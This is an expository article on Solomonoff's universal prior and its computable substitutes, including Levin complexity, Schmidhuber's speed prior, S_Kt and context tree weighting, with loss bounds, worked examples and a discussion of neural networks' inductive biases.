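# Computable approximations of universal induction and the inductive biases of neural networks

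## Universal prediction and why no computer can carry it out

Universal induction, also known as Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical theory of how to predict data without knowing beforehand what kind of pattern the data contain. It began with Ray Solomonoff's proposal, in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), to give each sequence of symbols a prior probability that depends on the lengths of the computer inputs that produce it. The theory predicts by combining all possible programs, giving more weight to shorter ones. In the long run it predicts about as well as any method that a computer can run, but no computer can carry it out.

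Researchers have therefore designed substitutes that a computer can run, many of which also penalise programs for their running time. More recently, they have asked whether neural networks, the learning systems behind current AI, behave like such a substitute. Large networks often predict new data well even though they could have fitted their training data in many other ways, and one possible explanation is a built-in preference for short programs.

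### Predicting one bit at a time

The theory deals with one task, predicting a sequence of zeros and ones bit by bit. Before each bit, a predictor assigns a probability to 0 and a probability to 1. Using only bits loses little generality, since text, images and measurements can all be encoded as bits.

The usual score is the log loss. If the predictor gave probability q to the bit that then arrived, its loss on that bit is −log₂ q. The loss is zero if q is 1, one bit if q is one half, two bits if q is a quarter, and infinite if q is zero. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to x as a whole. Solomonoff (2009) explains in *Algorithmic Probability* that if a predictor gives a whole text probability S, arithmetic coding can store the text in about −log₂ S bits. This length is about equal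 to the predictor's total loss on the text, so a predictor with low loss is also a good compressor.

Regret is a predictor's total loss minus a rival's on the same data. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses regret to state what universal prediction achieves. Regret requires no assumption about where the data come from. A predictor with low regret can do badly only on data where the rival also does badly.

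### Weighing programs by their length

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. The theory uses a variant, the monotone machine, which reads its program from an input tape and writes its results on an output tape, where it never erases them. Some programs halt, some print for ever, and some run for ever without printing anything more.

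The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than the record reproduces it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two toy Python programs. Printing zeros for ever takes two lines, while printing ten zeros and then ones for ever takes a counter and several more lines. Both outputs begin with ten zeros, so someone who has seen ten zeros and prefers short programs will expect another zero.

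The universal prior M turns this preference into probabilities. Suppose that fair coin flips supply the bits on the input tape. The chance that the first flips spell out a particular program p is 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the length of p in bits. M(x) is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\;U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

Here U(p) is the output of the universal machine U on program p. The sum includes only minimal programs, as Neth points out. If the machine prints x after reading p, it also prints x on every longer input that starts with p, so including those inputs would count the same coin flips twice. One 10-bit program contributes as much as 1,024 20-bit programs. The shortest program for x is enough to guarantee that M(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)).

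The predicted probability that the next bit is 1, after the data x, is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. The probabilities for 0 and 1 can sum to less than one, because some programs print x and then never print another bit. These programs add weight to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1). Mathematicians call a function that can lose probability in this way a semimeasure. Solomonoff rescaled the two probabilities so that they sum to one, and Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that the rescaled version predicts just as well.

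### What a mixture guarantees

The strength of M comes from a general fact about averaging predictors. Take any list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, and so on, and give each a positive weight wᵢ so that the weights sum to at most one. The mixture ξ gives a sequence x the probability Σ wᵢνᵢ(x). In use, the mixture starts from the initial weights and, after each bit, multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability which that predictor gave to the bit. Predictors that do well thus gain influence over the next prediction. The guarantee takes two lines:

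$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\nu_i(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The first line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, and the second follows by taking logarithms of both sides. The left side of the second line is the mixture's total loss, and the right side is the total loss of predictor i plus a fixed amount. The mixture's regret against any predictor i in the mixture is therefore at most log₂(1/wᵢ), for every sequence of any length.

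M is a mixture of this kind because, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland explain in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), a random input begins with the description of a given machine with probability 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of that description in bits, and U then imitates that machine. A rival that takes 100 bits to describe therefore has a weight of 2^(−100), and M's total regret against it over the whole sequence is at most 100 bits. Over a million bits of data, that is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction, whereas a predictor that always answers "one half" loses a full bit each time. If the rival predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, M's total loss is at most 100 bits. M loses at least one bit whenever it gives the coming bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence runs.

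Solomonoff gives a similar result for data from a random source. If the shortest description of the source has k bits, the expected sum of the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones is at most (k ln 2)/2, even over an infinite sequence. When k is 100, this bound is about 35.

These guarantees weaken as the rival's description gets longer. Against a rival with a million-bit description, M's regret could reach a million bits. On a million-bit sequence, that is no better than always assigning probability one half to the next bit.

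### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no program can have the same guarantee against every computable rival. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to find a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument as a conflict between requiring a method to eventually pick up any pattern that a computer can generate and requiring the method itself to be computable.

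Take any computable predictor P, and build a sequence as follows.

1. Run P before any data have arrived and read off its probability for a 1.
2. If that probability is below one half, write down a 1. Otherwise write down a 0.
3. Run P on the bits written so far, read off its probability for a 1 as the next bit, and apply the same rule.
4. Continue for ever.

At every step, P assigns a probability of at most one half to the bit that appears, so its total loss after n bits is at least n. The sequence is computable, because a program for it needs only the code of P and a few extra lines that reverse each prediction. A predictor that contains this program predicts every bit with certainty and has zero loss, so P's regret against it grows without limit.

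The defeating sequence can be simple. If P always gives a 1 probability one half, the rule produces 0000…, since ties go to zero. A slightly better predictor is Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a 1 from past frequencies. After n₀ zeros and n₁ ones, it gives a 1 the probability (n₁+1)/(n₀+n₁+2). This probability starts at one half, so the first bit is 0. It then falls to one third, so the second bit is 1, which brings the probability back to one half. The result is the alternating sequence 010101…, which Laplace's rule never learns to predict.

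Ebtekar and colleagues explain that adding the successful rival to P's own mixture does not help for long. The enlarged predictor is still computable, so the same construction yields a new sequence that defeats it, and systematically adding many such rivals makes the predictor drastically slower. They also observe that the rival needs only about as much computing time as the predictor it beats, so the argument does not depend on very slow programs.

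*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that a predictor able to learn all sequences of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The result covers predictors that output a single guess instead of a probability, and it holds even if they have unlimited time and data. Each such predictor fails on some sequence whose program is longer than the predictor by only a constant, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. Some predictors only slightly longer than the bound can learn all sequences of complexity up to n.

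The diagonal construction fails against M only because M is not computable. Leike and Hutter show that the construction and the mixture bound together prove this. Suppose a program could compute M's predictions. The construction would then give a computable sequence whose first t bits have probability at most 2^(−t) under M, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But M is a mixture that includes a predictor for that sequence with some fixed positive weight w, so the probability can never fall below w. These two bounds contradict each other for large t.

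### Approaching M without knowing how close one is

A computer can still approximate M(x) from below. It runs a few steps of every program in turn and adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total as soon as the output of a program p begins with x. The total never decreases, and it converges to M(x). But there is no signal for when to stop, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might print the rest of x at the next one. Alan Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no general procedure can distinguish such a program from one that will never print anything more.

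Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such totals. Suppose the programs found so far give M(x) a total of 4/256 and M(x1) a total of 3/256, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 75%. If a slow six-bit program then prints x followed by a 0, it adds 4/256 to the total for x and nothing to the total for x1, and the estimate drops to 37.5%. Another slow program could raise it again. Leike and Hutter prove that M's predictions are limit-computable and nothing stronger. There is a program whose successive answers converge to the right value, but they can move away from it on the way, and nobody can tell when they are close.

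In *Main Points of Algorithmic Probability* (1985), Solomonoff accepted that the size of the error in a computable approximation is necessarily unknown. Solomonoff later argued that this ignorance is harmless because an approximation's distance from M is of no practical interest. A forecaster wants to know how well the approximation will predict new data, and can estimate that by testing it on held-out data.

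This is a reasonable answer for a forecaster with a particular problem, but it gives up the claim to universality. As Sterkenburg explains, anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the calculation, and the rule for when to stop is either computable or not. If it is computable, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. If it is not, the procedure is again one that no computer can carry out. Every usable approximation to M therefore fails on some computable sequences. Approximations differ in which sequences they fail on and in how much computing time they need.

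### The choice of reference machine

Program length depends on the programming language, so K and M both depend on the choice of universal machine. This dependence is bounded because universal machines can simulate one another. If machine V produces x from a program of k bits, machine U can produce x from that program plus an interpreter for V. If the interpreter is c bits long, the complexity of x on U is at most k + c, and c is the same for every x. This result is called the invariance theorem. For prediction, it means that the version of M built on U has a regret of at most c bits against the version built on V.

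A fixed number of bits hardly matters on a long enough sequence, but it can matter a great deal on a short one. With an interpreter of 1,000 bits and only 200 bits of data, the bound allows the two versions to disagree about everything. Neth contrasts a "natural" machine, on which "all zeros" has a shorter program than "some zeros, then ones", with a "gruesome" machine, whose basic instructions make the second program shorter. After the same run of zeros, a prior based on the gruesome machine may favour a one. Nothing in the theory singles out the natural machine. Sterkenburg adds that, for any particular sequence, two machines can be chosen to make the difference in complexity arbitrarily large.

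Defenders of the theory reply that the versions of M based on different machines come to agree as data accumulate, except on a set of sequences to which they give probability zero. Neth shows that this reply is not available for computable approximations. Putnam's argument implies that each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and this sequence may differ between two approximations. In that case no theorem guarantees that they converge, and they can even move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

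Solomonoff at first regarded the dependence on a machine as a serious flaw, but later valued it because he saw the choice of machine as the way a forecaster brings in prior knowledge. In a related approach, Ebtekar and colleagues give the machine access to a store of background information, so a program can refer to an existing interpreter or data set in a few bits instead of containing it. The constant is then small for languages and methods already in the store, but the predictions depend on what the store contains.

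### How neural networks come to prefer one solution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. The simplest kind consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed non-linear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The architecture is the part that stays fixed during training, such as the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the connections between them. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute one particular function.

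Training begins with initialisation, which sets the weights to random values, usually small ones. The network then makes predictions on training examples, and a loss function scores them. For language models this is the same log loss as above, with words or pieces of words in place of bits. Gradient descent works out how the loss L would change if each weight w rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times, usually on a small random batch of examples. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

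$$w\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size is η, and λ sets the strength of the decay. For plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so weights stay large only where this reduces the prediction error enough to offset the added penalty.

Modern networks often have many more weights than they need to fit their training data, and a great many settings of those weights fit equally well. Some of these settings compute exactly the same function. For example, the function stays the same if two units in a layer are swapped together with their connections, or if every weight leading into a ReLU unit is doubled and every weight leading out of it is halved. Other settings agree on the training examples but differ on other inputs, so the choice among them affects the network's predictions.

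Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return a whole number in the same range. Suppose the training examples map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these examples, and they are split equally among the 19 possible outputs for the input 0. The function f(x) = x gives 0, while x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, fits the examples just as well and gives 9. The data therefore cannot determine the output for 0, and the no-free-lunch theorems generalise this point to every learner.

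A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of these functions to another. In M the bias is explicit, since the weight 2^(−|p|) appears in the definition. A neural network's bias results from its architecture, initialisation, gradient descent and weight decay acting together. Nobody writes down a formula for it, so researchers have to work out from theorems and experiments which functions the network favours.

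## Priors that charge programs for running time

M weighs a program only by its length. A 100-bit program that finishes within a second gets the same weight as a 100-bit program that runs for longer than the age of the universe. Since no general test can tell a slow program from one that will never print anything more, a computable substitute for M needs a rule for when to stop running a program. It can exclude all programs over a fixed length or running time, replace programs with a narrower class of predictors that all run quickly, or keep every program and give the slow ones less weight.

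### Fixed limits on length and steps

The simplest rule sets a maximum length of l bits and a maximum of t steps, and adds up 2^(−|p|) over only the programs p that print the data within these limits. Computing this sum takes about t·2^l steps. With limits of 30 bits and a million steps, that is about 10^15 steps, or nearly two weeks on a machine that runs a billion steps a second. Each further bit of length doubles the time. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) mentions an agent (a system that chooses actions as well as making predictions) with limits of this kind. It outperforms any other agent within the same limits, and its computing time is also of the order of t·2^l.

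The hard limits above give zero weight to a 31-bit program and to a short program that needs even one step too many. No amount of data can raise a weight of zero, so the mixture guarantee doesn't cover sequences that only such programs produce.

Limits that grow with the data help somewhat. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) discusses a method Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which limits program length and running time according to the number of bits n in the data. If the length limit grows like the logarithm of n and the time limit like a fixed power of n, Vovk's predictor itself runs in time polynomial in n. But the user has to choose the power beforehand, and a predictor built for sources that need n² steps may never learn a source that needs n³.

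### Context tree weighting

Restricting the class of predictors can make an exact mixture fast to compute. The standard example is context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues developed in 1995 for data compression. Its predictors use only the last few bits to predict the next one. A predictor might use one probability when the last bit was 1, another when the last two bits were 10, and a third when they were 00. These contexts form the leaves of a small tree. In an example from *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011), the string 1110 ends in the context 10, so the tree gives a probability of 0.3 that the next bit is 1.

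The method has to learn both the tree and the probabilities at its leaves. It estimates the probabilities with a close relative of Laplace's rule. If n₀ zeros and n₁ ones have followed a context, the estimated probability that the next bit is a 1 is (n₁+½)/(n₀+n₁+1). After one zero and three ones, this is 0.7.

For the tree, it takes a mixture over all trees of depth at most D. There are 2 trees of depth at most 1, 26 of depth at most 3, and 458,330 of depth at most 5. Each tree has a weight of 2^(−Γ), where Γ is the length of a binary code for the tree's shape. The code lists the tree's nodes starting from the root, with a 1 for each branching point and a 0 for each leaf, but omits the 0 for leaves at depth D, which cannot branch. The three-leaf tree above has the code 10100 when D is 3, so its weight is 2^(−5). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the method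 as a feasible approximation to M in which this code length stands in for Kolmogorov complexity.

Nobody has to go through the trees one at a time. Let KT_c(x) be the probability that the counting rule gives to the bits of x that followed context c, and let W_c(x) be the mixture over all ways of continuing the tree from c. Then, for any context that can still branch,

$$W_c(x)=\tfrac12\,KT_c(x)+\tfrac12\,W_{0c}(x)\,W_{1c}(x)$$

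The first term covers the trees that stop at c, and the second covers those that extend at least one bit further back. At the maximum depth, only the counting rule remains. A new bit changes the counts only in the contexts that match the most recent data, so the program updates D+1 nodes. With D equal to 5, it makes six updates per bit instead of updating 458,330 separate predictors.

Veness and colleagues' formula also gives a good regret bound. On a million bits of data, the regret is less than 36 bits against the three-leaf tree with the best possible fixed probabilities. Five of these bits are for describing the shape of the tree, and the rest are for learning its three probabilities. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) uses an adapted version of the method in an agent, in place of the mixture over all programs.

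However, context tree weighting cannot recognise some simple patterns. A program that counts in binary, printing 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on without gaps, is short and runs quickly. In its output, all patterns of a given length become equally common in the long run, so a predictor that looks back a fixed number of bits eventually gives each next bit a probability of about one half. A mixture that includes the counting program would soon predict every bit correctly.

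### Levin complexity and universal search

A charge for running time keeps all programs in the mixture. The usual charge comes from the work of the computer scientist Leonid Levin, and the complexity measure built on it is the Levin complexity, Kt:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\,|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)\,\}$$

Here t(p,x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Because log₂(2t) = log₂ t + 1, doubling the running time increases the penalty as much as adding one bit to the program. The time penalty is about 10 bits for a program that takes a thousand steps and about 20 bits for one that takes a million.

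The reason for this exchange rate lies in a search method that Levin described in 1973. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633. Levin search runs all programs in phases:

1. In phase i, take every program p of at most i bits.
2. Run p for 2^(i−|p|) steps, including the time needed to check its answer.
3. If an answer is correct, stop. Otherwise go on to phase i+1, where every program gets twice as many steps.

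Phase i runs each program p for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so in phase 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, a 9-bit program gets 2, and a 10-bit program gets 1. A program that needs t steps succeeds in the first phase where i is at least |p| + log₂ t. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, because the probabilities 2^(−|p|) of generating each program by coin flips sum to at most one. Finding the answer through program p therefore takes 2^|p| × t steps, up to a small constant factor. Searching for programs one bit longer doubles this number, and so does allowing each program twice as much time, which is why both changes raise Kt by the same amount.

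If a program p solves a class of problems quickly, Levin search solves them too, but slower by a factor of 2^|p|, where |p| is the length of p in bits. This factor does not depend on the size of the problem, but for a 50-bit program it is about 10^15. Hutter gives an algorithm that avoids it by also searching for mathematical proofs that a program is correct and fast. Its running time is at most five times the proven time bound of any such program, plus the time needed to find the proof and compute the bound. The time for the proof search grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so Hutter's algorithm as it stands is no more practical than Levin search.

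A search can do much better if it reuses what it has already found. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes experiments with OOPS, a program that searches for solutions to a series of tasks and keeps earlier solutions available as building blocks. On an ordinary personal computer, OOPS took about 0.3 days to learn to print any number of 1s followed by equally many 2s. Within a few more days, it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks. The experiments ran this solution for up to 30 disks, which require about a billion moves. The researchers helped by supplying a programming language with suitable instructions, including ones for recursion, that shorten the program OOPS has to find.

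### From a search to a prior

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned Levin search into a prior. Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, first removes the goal of the search. The resulting algorithm, FAST, runs programs in the same phases as before, with 2^(i−|p|) steps in phase i for each program p of at most i bits, and prints every output without checking it. A string x first appears in phase Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number. FAST computes every computable sequence in parallel, each about as quickly as its fastest program would, apart from a factor that does not depend on the length of the output.

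Schmidhuber's speed prior, S_Fast, gives phase i a weight of 2^(−i) and each program within the phase a weight of 2^(−|p|):

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\text{ prints }x\text{ in phase }i}2^{-|p|}$$

A program that succeeds in one phase also succeeds in all later ones, where its contribution halves each time, so the later phases together add only as much again as the first success. The first success comes in a phase numbered about |p| + log₂ t, and there the program contributes about 2^(−|p|−log₂ t) × 2^(−|p|). Filan and colleagues use this argument to show that, up to a constant factor,

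$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\text{ prints }x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

The prior therefore penalizes each program's length twice. An equivalent random procedure, which Schmidhuber calls GUESS, shows why. GUESS tosses a coin until it gets heads and, if this took i tosses, allows itself 2^i steps. It then runs a program, choosing each bit by a coin toss and halving the time allowance whenever the program reads another bit. A long program is therefore less likely because the tosses must produce more bits correctly, and because it needs a larger initial allowance, which is itself less likely.

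Schmidhuber had earlier used an almost identical procedure to search for short, fast programs that write out the weights of a small neural network. On several toy problems, the networks it found generalised from a few examples much better than networks trained by traditional learning methods. The search favoured short, fast programs by design, so the result does not show whether gradient descent also favours them.

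Filan and colleagues propose a second speed prior, S_Kt, which uses the cost in the definition of Kt directly:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\text{ prints }x}2^{-(|p|+\log_2 t(p,x))}=\sum_{p\text{ prints }x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

S_Kt is M with each program's weight divided by its running time. It gives equal weight to all programs that succeed in a given phase, whereas S_Fast weights them by length a second time.

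Dividing by time solves the problem of when to stop. Under M, a six-bit program adds 2^(−6) to the total however long it takes, but under S_Kt it adds less than a billionth of that if it takes more than a billion steps. For S_Fast, all phases after phase k together add at most 2^(−k). A computer can therefore run phases until the possible error is as small as the user wants, although this can take an enormous number of steps.

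### Three programs for one string

Suppose three programs print the same million-bit string. Program A is 100 bits long and takes 2^60 steps, which is more than 36 years at a billion steps a second. Program B is 130 bits long and takes 2^25 steps, or about a thirtieth of a second. Program C contains the whole string and copies it out, so it is about a million bits long and takes 2^20 steps. The table gives each program's charge in bits under each prior. A charge of k bits gives a program a weight of 2^(−k), so the program with the smallest charge has the most weight. The last column is for a prior that charges one bit per step instead of one bit per doubling of the number of steps.

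| Program | M | S_Kt | S_Fast | One bit per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 bits, 2^60 steps) | 100 | 160 | 260 | about 1.2 × 10^18 |
| B (130 bits, 2^25 steps) | 130 | 155 | 285 | about 33.6 million |
| C (about 10^6 bits, 2^20 steps) | about 1 million | about 1 million | about 2 million | about 2 million |

M ignores running time and gives A 2^30 times the weight of B, because A is 30 bits shorter. B runs 2^35 times faster, so S_Kt gives B 2^5, or 32, times the weight of A. S_Fast counts the 30 extra bits of B twice, which makes 60 bits for length against 35 for time, so it gives A 2^25 times the weight of B. A prior can therefore penalise running time and still give more weight to a program that takes 36 years than to one that finishes almost at once.

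With a charge of one bit per step, the literal listing beats both. A shorter program can save at most about a million bits of length, and about a million extra steps would cancel that saving. It can therefore beat the listing only if it finishes in less than twice the time needed to copy the string. Such a prior would favor the listing over nearly all patterns, and it would predict little, since a listing of the data so far contains no information about the next bit. A logarithmic charge avoids this, because even A's 2^60 steps add only 60 bits. Anyone who adds a time penalty, including researchers who would use one to influence the training of neural networks, must also choose how to weigh running time against program length.

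### What makes a prior a speed prior

Filan and colleagues name two properties that justify the term "speed prior". They prove that S_Kt has both, as Schmidhuber had done for S_Fast, and they know of no other priors that do.

Under S_Kt, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t, counting a string and its continuations only once. This is because S_Kt divides the weight 2^(−|p|) of every program p that prints such a string by more than t, and the undivided weights sum to at most one.

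Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so under this prior all strings of n bits together have a probability of at most about 1/n. Even a program that prints only zeros loses weight as its output grows, whereas under M it would keep its full weight.

The other property is that slow explanations drop out as data accumulate. Suppose that some program p prints the first n bits of a sequence within f(n) steps, and that g(n) grows faster than f(n). As n increases, the share of the prior contributed by programs that need more than g(n) steps tends to zero. Together these slow programs contribute at most 1/g(n), while p alone contributes at least 2^(−|p|)/f(n). The ratio of the second bound to the first grows without limit, because the program's length |p| is fixed.

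However, a faster program may not outweigh a shorter, slower one until the data is very long. Suppose one program needs n³ steps to print n bits, while another needs only n² steps but is 30 bits longer. Under S_Kt, the slower program has more weight until n reaches 2^30, or about a billion bits. Under S_Fast, it has more weight until n reaches 2^60.

### Why data might come from fast processes

These properties are useful for prediction only if real data tend to come from fast programs. Schmidhuber's argument that they do starts by assuming that a deterministic computation produces the whole history of the universe, including the events that look random. This strong assumption about physics goes back to the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse. Solomonoff's theory requires only that the probabilities be computable, so it allows for truly random events.

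Schmidhuber then argues that whatever carries out this computation probably has limited resources. A "Great Programmer" who wanted to run all possible universes efficiently would choose FAST, which runs every universe at close to its best possible speed. Each phase of FAST takes about twice as much computation as the one before, and people are less likely to start a computation the more resources it needs, so Schmidhuber gives each phase half the probability of the previous one. Everything that needs more than t steps then has a total probability of about 1/t. He rejects a strict cut-off, for example at polynomial running times, as arbitrary.

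If one accepts the assumption about physics, the argument gives some reason to put less weight on data that takes longer to compute, but it does not establish exactly how fast the weight should fall with computing time t. A programmer more reluctant to run long computations might make the probability fall like 1/t². That would do little harm to someone who predicts with S_Kt, since S_Kt gives every string at least as much weight as the steeper prior would. The serious risk is that nature has no bias toward short computations at all.

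Schmidhuber derives at least partly testable predictions from the theory. Neutron decay should follow a hidden pattern produced by a fast pseudorandom generator, a program whose output only looks random. The probability that the universe will last 2^n times longer than it has so far should be at most about 2^(−n). He also predicts that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", because it would require exponentially growing resources.

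The main objection, which also comes from quantum computing, is that physics may take a great deal of computation to simulate. Schmidhuber's argument fits well with the extended Church–Turing thesis, which says that an ordinary computer with access to random bits can efficiently simulate any realistic model of computation (Catt and Hutter, 2020, *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*). A working quantum computer may refute this thesis. The state of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, is a list of 2^n numbers, and the obvious classical simulation updates the list at every operation. *The universe as quantum computer* (2013) argues that quantum mechanics rules out any finite, classical, digital model of the world in which each place is affected only by its neighbours. This does not rule out Schmidhuber's proposal, which allows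 the hidden pattern to connect distant events, but the proposal has to give up the kind of simulation that needs the least computation. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) goes further and suggests that a computer able to simulate the universe would need to be as large as the universe and use as much energy.

In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago used 70 error-corrected qubits to run a computation in about 15 minutes that leading classical methods could not perform, according to the University of Chicago's *IBM, UChicago demonstrate ‘quantum advantage’*. The comparison covers only the best classical methods found so far, and IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* mentions a tracker that continues to test such claims against new ones.

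This is evidence against Schmidhuber's prediction, but it is weaker than it looks because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of running time. Updating 2^70 numbers through the roughly 2,900 operations that the university lists would take about 2^82 classical steps, for which S_Kt's penalty is only about 82 bits. A rival theory in which quantum computers stop working above 50 qubits would reduce that penalty by about 20 bits, but stating the extra rule might well take more bits than that. With 1,000 error-corrected qubits, the reduction would be about 950 bits, and S_Kt would give the rival theory a much higher probability. If quantum computers of that size work, and nobody finds a fast classical way to simulate them, a speed prior based on classical computing time will have been badly wrong about physics.

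One possible answer is to count the steps of a quantum computer. The choice of reference machine then matters much more than it does for M. Ordinary universal machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. A slowdown from t steps to t² only doubles the charge for time, from log₂ t to 2 log₂ t. The best known general simulations of quantum machines on classical ones are exponentially slower. The charge for a million quantum steps would be about 20 bits on a quantum machine and, in the worst case, something like a million bits on a classical one. M avoids this problem because it ignores running time. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) explains that a classical computer can compute everything a quantum computer can, even if it needs thousands of years where the quantum computer needs seconds.

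The objection is also weaker for most everyday data. A program can print a record of the tides using a quick formula and a list of the formula's errors, instead of simulating every water molecule. The list makes the program longer, and each bit of it adds one bit to the program's penalty under S_Kt and two under S_Fast. A fast approximation with corrections therefore compares less favorably with an exact but slow simulation under S_Fast than under S_Kt.

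## How well speed priors predict and what they cost to compute

A prior that favours fast programs should predict data from a fast source well. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) derived loss bounds for predictions based on S_Fast, but according to Filan and colleagues, the only such bounds known before their work applied to data drawn from a prior like S_Fast. They proved the first bound for a broad class of sources, using their own variant, S_Kt.

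### The loss bound for S_Kt

The bound covers every source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. Let μ(x) be the probability that the source's output begins with x. Given any string x, the program must return a fraction ν(x) in time polynomial in the length of x. This fraction must be at least some fixed share of μ(x), such as a tenth, for every x. The function ν must also be a semimeasure, so that it could itself be used for prediction.

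Each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so that the total loss is the number of errors. An informed predictor, which knows the true probabilities, makes the guess with the lowest expected loss, and the S_Kt predictor does the same using the probabilities from S_Kt. If L is the informed predictor's expected total loss over n symbols, the S_Kt predictor's expected total loss is higher by at most

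$$2D+2\sqrt{L\,D}$$

D is the expected regret of S_Kt in log loss against the true source, measured with natural logarithms. Filan and colleagues prove that D grows no faster than log n, where n is the number of guesses. If the informed predictor makes 100,000 errors in a million guesses and D is 100, the S_Kt predictor makes at most about 6,500 more errors, which raises the error rate from 10% to at most 10.7%. As n grows, the number of extra errors per guess tends to zero.

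The formula comes from a general theorem about mixtures, so the new work is in bounding D. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* notes that theorems of this type hold on average over the data a source might produce, not for every individual sequence.

To bound D, the proof turns the estimates ν into a program that can print any string x, and then calculates how much S_Kt penalizes that program. The program is a decoder. It treats its input bits as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and gives each possible output an interval as wide as that output's probability. For example, if a source prints a 1 three quarters of the time, numbers below 0.25 stand for outputs that start with 0, and all other numbers stand for outputs that start with 1. Within the second group, numbers from 0.25 to 0.4375 stand for 10 and the rest for 11. If the first input bit is 1, the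 number is at least 0.5, so the decoder can print 11 immediately. Whenever the bits read so far don't determine the next output symbol, the decoder reads another bit.

S_Kt charges for three things:

- The description of the decoder has a fixed length that does not depend on x.
- The input bits for x number at most −log₂ ν(x) + 2. Two extra bits are enough because every interval contains one that starts and ends at round binary numbers and is at least a quarter as wide.
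- The running time is polynomial in n on average, since the decoder estimates 2n probabilities and each estimate takes polynomial time. Its logarithm therefore grows like log n.

The informed predictor's log loss is −log₂ μ(x), which cancels the term for the input bits up to a constant. The difference is a constant plus a multiple of log n, and both the constant and the multiplier depend on the source. S_Kt(x) is therefore at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n. An exponential factor would not show learning, because a predictor that always gives the next bit probability one half never learns, yet it gives every string of length n a probability of at least μ(x)/2^n.

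### A deterministic example

Suppose a 100-bit program prints the data and needs n² steps for the first n symbols. A million symbols then take 10^12 steps, and log₂ 10^12 is about 40. This program alone gives the data a probability of at least about 2^(−140) under S_Kt, so the total log loss is at most about 140 bits, compared with at most 100 bits under M.

The difference between the bounds under S_Kt and M grows slowly with sequence length. For a billion symbols, the bound is about 160 bits under S_Kt and still 100 bits under M.

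As with M, the bound in bits limits the number of wrong guesses, here to 140 in the first million symbols. Another measure of error is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that a predictor gives to the wrong bit. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states that for M this sum is at most k ln 2 plus a constant when the sequence has a k-bit description. For k = 100, k ln 2 is about 69. The same calculation for S_Kt gives about 97 over a million symbols.

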